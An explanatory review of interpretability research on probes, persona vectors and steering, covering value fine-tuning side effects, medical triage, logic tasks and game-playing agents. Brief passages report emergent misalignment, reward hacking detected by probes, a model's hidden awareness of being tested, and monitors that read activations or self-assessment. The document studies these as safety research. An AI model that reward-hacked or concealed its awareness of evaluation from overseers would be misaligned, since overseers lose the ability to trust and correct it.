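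The researchers fine-tuned four open models, two OLMo-3 and two Qwen3 models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, covering 49 values. They trained the models either on pairs of replies, one of which fitted the value better, or on example replies to imitate. They then tested every fine-tuned model on all 66 values, using scenarios in which two values conflict.

Suppose a model's score for following a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a before training and a′ afterwards. The shift is (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises and (a′ − a)/a if it falls. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as −0.5. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs, the average shift was 0.33 for the trained value. The average size of the shift for other values was 0.18, so the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect.

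To make the forecast, the researchers had each original model write replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it. The difference between the average activations on the two sets is a persona vector, the kind of direction researchers use for steering. They used the cosine similarity between two values' vectors to forecast how much training on one value would raise the other. A second method used the direction in which training on these replies would push the activations.

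Across the eight combinations of model and training method, the best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured shifts. Similarity between written descriptions of the values, computed by a separate text model, reached only 0.05. Comparing the example replies with that same text model worked considerably better than comparing the descriptions, but still worse than using the activations. Some of the improvement therefore came from using examples of behaviour, not from access to the model's activations.

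Liu and colleagues made these forecasts without using any measured shifts, so the forecasts count as predictions made before the outcome. But they only rank pairs of values. We can't tell from a similarity of 0.3 how large the shift will be, or even whether the score will rise. A correlation of 0.45 also leaves about four fifths of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty. This limitation accounts for little of the error here, since the best possible symmetric forecast would have reached 0.89.

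Asymmetry was a bigger problem in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a related study that steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in the effects.

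Ong and colleagues did better by using runs without steering to estimate how an added direction would change as it passed through later layers. They then applied a probe for each behaviour to the result. For 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it flagged, their method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. But the forecast only had to follow a signal through a fixed network, because steering, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged.

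They also found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected. If the same is true of fine-tuning, it may help explain the modest correlation of 0.45, because the similarity between two values does not indicate how easily either one shifts.

Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to forecast how robust a model would be after training on several values. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation and checked whether the model went back to following that value. Sets with more similar persona vectors tended to produce more robust models (correlation 0.43), while similarity between descriptions did not significantly correlate with robustness. They had picked the 64 sets to cover a wide range of similarity, so the correlation would probably be weaker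 among sets chosen at random.

### Early directions that still steer the finished model

A forecast of this kind is more plausible if the directions it relies on survive later training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, a model with released copies from throughout its training. They extracted persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 stages of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They then added them to the activations of the finished chat model.

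Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from this early period could steer the finished model. Vectors from later stages generally had larger effects. Humour developed much more slowly than the other traits and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except for "evil", the trait that matters most for safety. Vectors for "evil" taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens still worked at the end of pretraining, but they had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

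The early OLMo vectors also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. Even at a single stage, vectors for "evil" extracted from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all of them increased the trait, so several directions can evidently produce the same behaviour.

The vectors therefore still predict the direction of steering's effect after later training, in that adding a vector will increase its trait. They existed before that training, but the study doesn't use them to forecast how the finished model behaves without steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training changes only how strongly the model expresses the traits, mostly when developers train on human or automated preferences, but a developer would want to know that strength in advance.

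### Which questions draw harmful answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow material, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also requires the change to be more than a loss of ability. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

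The harm varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's activations could predict which questions would get harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its coding version on financial advice or insecure code, and other language models scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict these scores from the original model's activations for each question.

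On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation in scores. On a set of 1,414 everyday questions, its typical error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the average.

The regression predicts a size for each question, but it doesn't forecast the fine-tuning, because it learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. Someone has to fine-tune the model and score hundreds of questions before using the regression. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with guessing the average and with shuffled scores. Predicting from each question's topic might have done as well.

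They then brought in the training data. Their hypothesis was that fine-tuning would change a test prompt's representation in much the same way as the training prompts' if the original model already represented them similarly. To test it, they did the following:

1. Find the 128 directions along which the original model's activations varied most across the training prompts.
2. For each test prompt, measure how much of its activation lies along these directions. This is the overlap.
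3. Fine-tune the model, and record how far the activation for every prompt has moved.
4. Measure how well the main movements of the training prompts can reconstruct the movement of each test prompt.

Test prompts with more overlap moved more like the training prompts. For activations at the last word of the prompt, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84 percent of the variation at layer 32 of 64, compared with about 3 percent for random directions. At the final layer, the curve explained only 26 percent.

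Researchers can calculate the overlap before fine-tuning, but here too they fitted the curve to known outcomes. The curve also predicts a change in the representation, not in the model's answers. The representations of two prompts can change in the same way while the model's answers to them still differ in how harmful they become.

### The same representation after different training

Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that the original representation alone doesn't determine how a model behaves after fine-tuning, since adding separating examples could change which feature the same pretrained model adopted. Extractability helped predict how many of these examples a model needed, but finding out how many it receives requires checking the training data.

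Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning models on chemistry questions from an online forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets used the same prompts, so the prompts' overlap with any test question was also the same. Both caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Fine-tuning the same model on different datasets also gave different scores for individual questions.

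Liu and colleagues' data on 49 trained values show that training clearly made a difference even when the model was the same. When they trained the same model by their two methods, which also used different data, the two sets of shifts correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. When they trained different models by the same method, the correlations were 0.87 to 0.94. Part of this agreement may come from the models themselves, because the similarities among their persona vectors followed similar patterns.

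The length of training also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on financial advice, runs that fitted the training data more closely produced more harmful answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and preserved more than 90 percent of performance on the intended task. A forecast would therefore need to include how the developer runs the training as well as what data they use.

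The evidence favours forecasting from the representation and the training together, but adding training data doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues computed persona vectors from the training pairs instead of generic replies, the forecast improved slightly, but not significantly. The method based on training directions became significantly worse. They suggest that the generic replies contrasted each value with its opposite more sharply than the training pairs did.

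A trial on another model currently looks more informative than either method for a developer who wants to know what training on a value will do. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the shifts in two models given the same training, twice the correlation they obtained from the model's own activations.

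## Medical triage by a language model: the answer is readable inside and missing from the output

Triage means deciding which patients need care most urgently. Suppose a language model misses an emergency in a patient's message, but a probe can detect it from the model's activations. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried four ways of correcting such misses by editing the activations, and none corrected even a quarter of them.

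### A probe at 0.982 and 65 hazards out of 144

The study used 200 cases written by a physician and 200 real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs.

The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, whether each case contained a hazard and what to do about it. The model answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

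Basu and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over all the words of each prompt and trained linear probes to predict the physicians' judgements from these averages. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted the model's detection rate of 45.1 percent from this score and reported a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

### Four attempts at a correction

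One of the four methods needed a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For each case, the researchers overwrote the values of 20 concepts. The other three methods edited Qwen's activations. The table shows the best result for each method. "Fixed" means the model missed a hazard before the edit and detected it afterward, and "broken" means the reverse.

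| Method | Fixed | Broken | Random edits of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| Raising sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none at this strength |

Overwriting concepts did more harm than good, and overwriting random concepts fixed more cases than overwriting the chosen ones. Steerling apparently sampled its words at random in these runs, so almost any disturbance could have changed the answer.

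The researchers found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards and raised the top 20, but no detection changed in any condition. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The complete lack of change is suspicious, because a software error that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result, and they report no check that rules this out. They could have tested whether the edit reached the next layer by fitting a new probe to that layer's activations.

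The paper's "activation patching" is closer to steering. At layer 22, the researchers added the difference between the average activations on detected and on missed hazards. For the steering test, they added the same kind of difference at layer 23, so the similar results aren't surprising. At strength 1, steering had no net benefit. It fixed 5 cases and broke 5, while a random direction fixed 7 and broke 7. At strength 5, steering fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke 6 more than it fixed, which is some evidence that the chosen direction matters.

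Even the best result may be too favourable. The researchers describe computing the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also report steering results only for hazards, so we don't know how many of the 256 benign cases the steered model would have flagged. On hazards alone, an edit that made the model recommend a doctor in every answer would fix all 79 misses without making any correct answer wrong.

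The steering experiment also didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe found. The probe separates hazards from benign cases, but the steering direction separates detected hazards from missed ones. The cosine similarity between the steering direction and the direction from benign cases to hazards was only 0.50. Of the four methods, only the sparse-autoencoder edit targeted features chosen for their association with hazards.

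The failure of these four edits doesn't show that Qwen's answers are hard to correct. Choosing features by association may be a poor method, as it was in Tiwari and colleagues' deception experiment, where most of the features closest to the probe's direction had little influence on the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Simpler methods may also work better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

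### Does the model know?

The 53-point gap is between two different measures. AUROC measures only ranking, while the detection rate depends on a threshold. Even with a perfect ranking, the detection rate can be zero if the threshold is too high. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe at layer 23 was right in 96 percent of cases and the model's answers were right in 70 percent, a difference of 26 points.

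The probe may also owe part of its score to the way the researchers assembled the cases.

| | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe could do well by recognising which half a case came from. Suppose it gave every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case:

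- In 132 × 188 = 24,816 pairs, the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is a real message, so the probe ranks them correctly.
- In 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, both cases come from the same half. These are ties, and each counts as half a success.
- In the remaining 12 × 68 = 816 pairs, the probe ranks the benign case higher.

The AUROC is (24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864, or about 0.83, although this probe has no medical information. Flagging every physician-written case as a hazard, and no others, would be right 80 percent of the time, which is better than Qwen's answers. Basu and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the two halves together. They report no separate score for either half and no control for the source of a case.

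However, the source can't explain the whole score. At an AUROC of 0.982, only about 680 pairs are in the wrong order. Even if all of them were among the 8,976 pairs within the physician-written half, that half's AUROC would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same reasoning shows only that the AUROC is at least about 0.70, and these messages are most like the cases a working triage system would receive.

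A high score within the physician-written half still wouldn't show that the model had recognised the danger. The AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing and the average over a prompt mostly reflects which words it contains. The later layers added less than 0.02 in total. A classifier that counted words might have done about as well, but the researchers didn't report such a baseline. The probe also learned from the physicians' labels which patterns go with hazards, so some of the medical judgement may be in the probe's weights rather than in Qwen.

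The model itself probably detected more than 65 of the 144 hazards. It often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognise. With a refined list of phrases, the count rose to 105. The original list would also have missed an answer that correctly warned of a privacy problem without recommending a doctor, and 21 of the hazards concerned privacy. But it would have counted an answer that described a symptom as "not life-threatening" as a detection, because "life-threatening" was on the list.

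Basu and colleagues argue that the program scored steered and unsteered answers in the same way, so it didn't bias the measured effects of steering. But if about half of the 79 misses were adequate answers that didn't use the phrases on the program's list, steering had no error to correct in those cases, and some of the 19 fixes may have been only changes of wording. The same problem affects their suggestion that the model "knows that it knows". They base it on the steering direction, which separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, but the phrase list also determined which hazards counted as detected.

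Even allowing for all this, 39 hazards remain undetected in the refined count. A probe can be fairly accurate even when the system's answer omits the hazard, and a simpler task shows how this can happen.

### A verdict lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Yet a linear probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

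To choose between "yes" and "no", the model computes a score for each word. The margin is the "yes" score minus the "no" score. It equals m = u·h, where h is the final representation and u is the output weights for "yes" minus those for "no". The model answers "yes" if m is above zero. This is a linear head of the kind described at the start of the report, and the researchers could read its score without a probe.

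The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. But all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.3, and two invalid ones have 2.6 and 1.9. The ranking is perfect, but the model answers "yes" to all four because their margins are above the threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 would make all four answers right.

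Villuri and colleagues made this correction on the real margins. They fitted a single threshold, about 2.93, on 29 types of argument, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every type. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and largely preserved the order of the margins. Accuracy rose to 82 percent.

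The probe still did better than the margin, by 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Recovering that extra information required access to the model's internals, while the rest was available from the scores for two words.

Written answers also lost information in another way. The 8-billion-parameter model was right in only 84.8 percent of its 1,200 free-text replies, 113 of which contained neither "yes" nor "no". Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2 percent accuracy. Searching the replies for keywords would have underestimated the model, much as the phrase list did in the triage study.

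Adjusting the threshold doesn't help if the ranking is wrong. When the researchers asked a 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options, meaning it ranked valid and invalid cases almost perfectly backwards. In other cases the model has no correct answer to recover. When the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both near chance, so the model had probably not worked out the position.

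The checks in this study make its probe results more convincing than those for triage. The probe scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4, and its score rose through the middle of the network, as we would expect if the model had to compute the verdict. It scored about 0.90 on invalid conclusions made from the same words as the valid ones. But some of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe on activations from the conclusion without the premises reached 0.82.

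Nobody has measured such a margin for the triage task. Basu and colleagues looked for six words, including "911" and "hospital", among the model's candidates for the first word of its reply. These words ranked 13,380th on average, even for the hazards the model detected. This rank is weak evidence about what the output contained, because a reply that recommends an ambulance rarely begins with "911". Asking Qwen for a plain "yes" or "no" and recording the margin would show whether it misses hazards mostly because of its decision threshold.

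### How much reaches the output

A yes-or-no answer has to discard most of what the model has represented, and usually this is harmless. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Then they trained probes to identify that object's properties from the model's hidden states and from its logits, the scores it gives possible answers.

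The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B as average accuracy across the possible values of each property.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | about 0.50 | 0.56 |
| The 30 to 40 highest scores | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The two scores that matter for the answer contained almost no information about the object's colour. But the model also computes scores for all the other words in its vocabulary, and 30 to 40 of these were enough to recover the colour about as well as from the hidden states. Some of this is unsurprising because the question often named the colour, but probes could also recover properties the question hadn't mentioned.

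So "missing from the output" can mean missing from the written answer but present in the margin, as validity was in the logic task, or missing from the margin but present in the scores for other words, as colour was here.

### When reading is enough

Basu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also run their probe beside the model and send a nurse any case where the probe's score passes a threshold, whatever the model had written. The probe would then be a monitor that uses the representation separately from the model.

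The flag depends only on z and the monitor, and the hospital knows exactly how the monitor works because it built it. For this purpose, then, it doesn't matter whether Qwen's later layers use the probe's direction. In effect, the hospital has put a new head on a frozen encoder, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with bird photographs. The difficulty of steering Qwen's answers doesn't count against the monitor either, because the nurse doesn't need the model's answer to change.

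The monitor does need to decode hazards reliably in the cases it will receive. An AUROC from a test set with 36 percent hazards isn't enough to establish this, because the AUROC could be the same in a setting where far more of the flags are false. Suppose a monitor flags 95 percent of hazards and 5 percent of benign cases. Among 1,000 cases like those in the test set, it would flag 342 hazards and 32 benign cases, so about 9 percent of the flags would be false. Among 1,000 real messages, with 6 percent hazards, it would flag 57 hazards and 47 benign cases, so about 45 percent of the flags would be false.

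The triage study also has too few real hazards to test a monitor properly. If a probe found 11 of the 12, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 65 to 99 percent. The hospital should compare the probe with a classifier that reads the patient's message directly, since the result at layer 0 suggests that Qwen's processing may add little. If developers later fine-tuned Qwen, z would change, and the hospital would have to test the monitor again.

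A monitor can instead rely on the model's own output. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that asks Claude after each reply whether the conversation involves a harmful request. At a threshold with 1 percent false alarms, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. A result at one threshold is more useful to an operator than an AUROC, but these figures measure agreement with another classifier, not whether the conversations were harmful. Unlike a probe, this method works only if the relevant information reaches the model's answer when someone asks for it.

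Developers are also building monitors that read activations. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The title of its report, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), makes a stronger claim than monitoring requires. A monitor can detect reward hacking from any internal signal that reliably accompanies it, whether or not the signal helps cause it.

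Other tools translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it hadn't written this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so it matters that the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

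*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from Anthropic, says that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

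## Agents in board games and grid worlds: from a decoded state to an action

The right move for an agent depends on more than its surroundings. Suppose three robots in the same corridor each correctly represent a key to the left and an exit to the right. The first has to fetch the key, so it should go left, while the second has to leave, so it should go right. The third also has to leave, but its policy usually picks "left" whatever it observes. A researcher using a probe would decode the same map from all three, but to predict their moves would also need to know each robot's goal and the rule that turns the map and the goal into a move.

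### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

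Probes with a hidden layer predicted the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent when applied to an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of those facts gives the colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate.

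To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the contents of one square. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded the new contents, and did the same in each later layer so that those layers could not restore the old board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

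Across 1,000 positions, the edited model made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from training examples, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from the decoded board. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the direction for the new contents. Average errors fell from about 2.7 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and to 0.02 when they erased one.

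However, the model can also reach an answer without relying on the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

A decoded board is enough to predict Othello-GPT's output because whether a move is legal depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Playing to win also requires choosing among the legal moves. Li and colleagues trained a second version on about 112,000 championship games, where players were presumably trying to win. They edited one square at a time and measured the effect on each model's top move. In the first version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, whereas many others also mattered in the championship version.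 The two models therefore seem to use the same kind of board differently, as we would expect if they had learned to predict moves made for different purposes. But the championship version had far less training data and predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time, so some of the difference may arise because it learned less well.

### Editing the plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid of 64 squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in model for simulating its moves. Each of the network's three main layers holds 32 numbers for every square. By applying linear probes to these numbers, the researchers could predict whether the agent would step onto the square later and from which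 side, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction.

These properties describe the agent's future behaviour, not its surroundings. Across the whole grid they form a plan, which already reflects a goal and a choice between routes. The probe therefore decodes something much closer to the decision than a map would be.

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent would normally take the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the direction that pointed into the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each kind.

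| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so some of them must have disrupted the short route almost as well as the probe's vectors did. The box results for layer 3 are the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the longer route after the edit, which suggests that the agent followed a new plan and was not just blocked from the old one.

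### Splitting a bad move into two losses

Researchers studying language models that act as agents have mostly decoded how the models represent their surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, walk through grids drawn in text. They could decode a coarse map from its activations, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. But knowing where a key is doesn't tell us that the agent will drift towards it. When a grid contained a key and no door to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its few suboptimal moves in these grids were towards the key.

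Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how far such an agent's moves depart from what its representation supports. They used the same model in a 9 × 9 grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. For each of 3,194 decisions, they estimated two things:

- The belief q(s) is the probability that probes assign to each possible state s, which consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open.
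- The value g(s) is how desirable each state is to the agent. The researchers inferred it from the agent's own moves by finding the values that made those moves most probable, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

Let v(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. In a known state, the regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen one. Expected local regret, Δ, is the average of this regret over the belief q. It splits exactly into two parts, where E is an average over q and a is the action the agent took:

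Δ = R + I

R = maxₐ′ E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ v(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[v(s, a′)]

R, the belief-action gap, is how much worse the agent's action is than the best single action given the belief. I, the value of perfect state information, is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose the belief gives probability 0.8 to the goal being on the left and 0.2 to it being on the right. The agent gets 1 if it goes toward the goal and 0 otherwise. It goes right, which has an expected value of 0.2. Going left would have had an expected value of 0.8, and an agent that knew where the goal was would always get 1. Expected regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, of which R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the agent had gone left, R would have been zero, and the remaining 0.2 would have come from not knowing the state.

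*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must infer hidden conditions from noisy symptoms, separates the same two losses without looking inside the model. It compares each agent with an ideal player that has the same information, because a better-informed player would outperform even an agent that made perfect use of what it knew.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities before the model wrote any reasoning and again just before it gave its action. The last two columns cover only states that were not in the probes' training data.

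| | Before, all | After, all | Before, unseen states | After, unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Meanwhile, the agent's location became harder to decode. The probe's accuracy in unseen states fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing among the 39 open squares. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without producing a sharper estimate of the state.

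But a less precise probe could produce much of this pattern by itself. If the belief in the example were 0.5 and 0.5, both actions would have an expected value of 0.5, so R would be zero and I would be 0.5 whichever action the agent took. Spreading out the belief tends to lower R and raise I even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The prompt also shows the agent's exact position, so the loss of precision may only mean that the last words of the reasoning encode the position less clearly. Computing the regret at the true position would avoid this problem.

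The inferred values are another weak point. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the agent's moves in held-out states before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it. With four possible moves, random guessing would get 25 percent right, and always guessing the most common move would do better. Suppose the agent in the example valued reaching a goal on the right at 5 instead of 1. Going right would then be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, more than the 0.8 for going left, and R would be zero. A researcher who assumed a value of 1 would report a gap of 0.6, even though the choice fit the agent's values. Some of the measured R may therefore come from errors in the value model. Because the researchers fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, some of the fall in R may also come from the second model's better fit.

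A control used the same kind of model, fitted to optimal moves instead of the agent's own. In a separate grid with four rooms, this raised accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. So the activations contain enough information to learn good moves, and the value model can express them. Its poor predictions of the agent's own moves could mean that those moves are noisy or that they don't follow fixed values.

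The study also has more direct, though limited, evidence of a gap. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. The question may have brought out information that the model had not used when it chose its move.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

The written reasoning strongly influenced the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the original move. They also added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched its preferred move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least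 0.95.

Editing activations worked much less well. A probe on the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning could predict how settled the model was on a move, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at these tokens produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations there with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8 percent of the time.

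We can infer little from this contrast about whether the model uses its decoded beliefs. The probe measured how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which move the model chose, and none of them altered the decoded position, key or door. The edits also changed at most 12 tokens, while the reasoning had a median length of 1,480, so the model could still use everything it had written earlier. Okcu and colleagues say their results don't show that the information is unused.

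Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that the choice of direction can matter greatly. They tested three language models in 5 × 5 grids where the agent could see only neighbouring squares but kept a record of what it had seen. They trained a linear probe to read how far each move would leave the agent from the goal. The probe identified the best move in at least about 98 percent of states, but the models chose it in only 41 to 64 percent.

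The probe had an advantage over the models because it had been trained on the correct answers, while the models had not been trained on the task. The researchers could also decode the observed map very accurately, so the probe may have learned to work out distances from it. In that case, the models had a good map but not necessarily a ranking of moves. When the agent had to go around an obstacle, the probe did better than a simple count of the rows and columns between each square and the goal, but this doesn't establish whether the ranking came from the models or the probe.

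Steering along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activations changed when the values of the moves changed, for instance when they marked a square as blocked instead of free. Adding this measured change to the activations shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. In a simulated web shop, they used the probe to decide which product to favour and the measured change to steer towards it. This raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a maximum of 1.

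A probe's direction may differ from the one along which the activations move. If the researchers had tried only the probe's direction, they might have concluded that value information has little influence on the models' choices. The same caution applies to the failed edits in the triage study.

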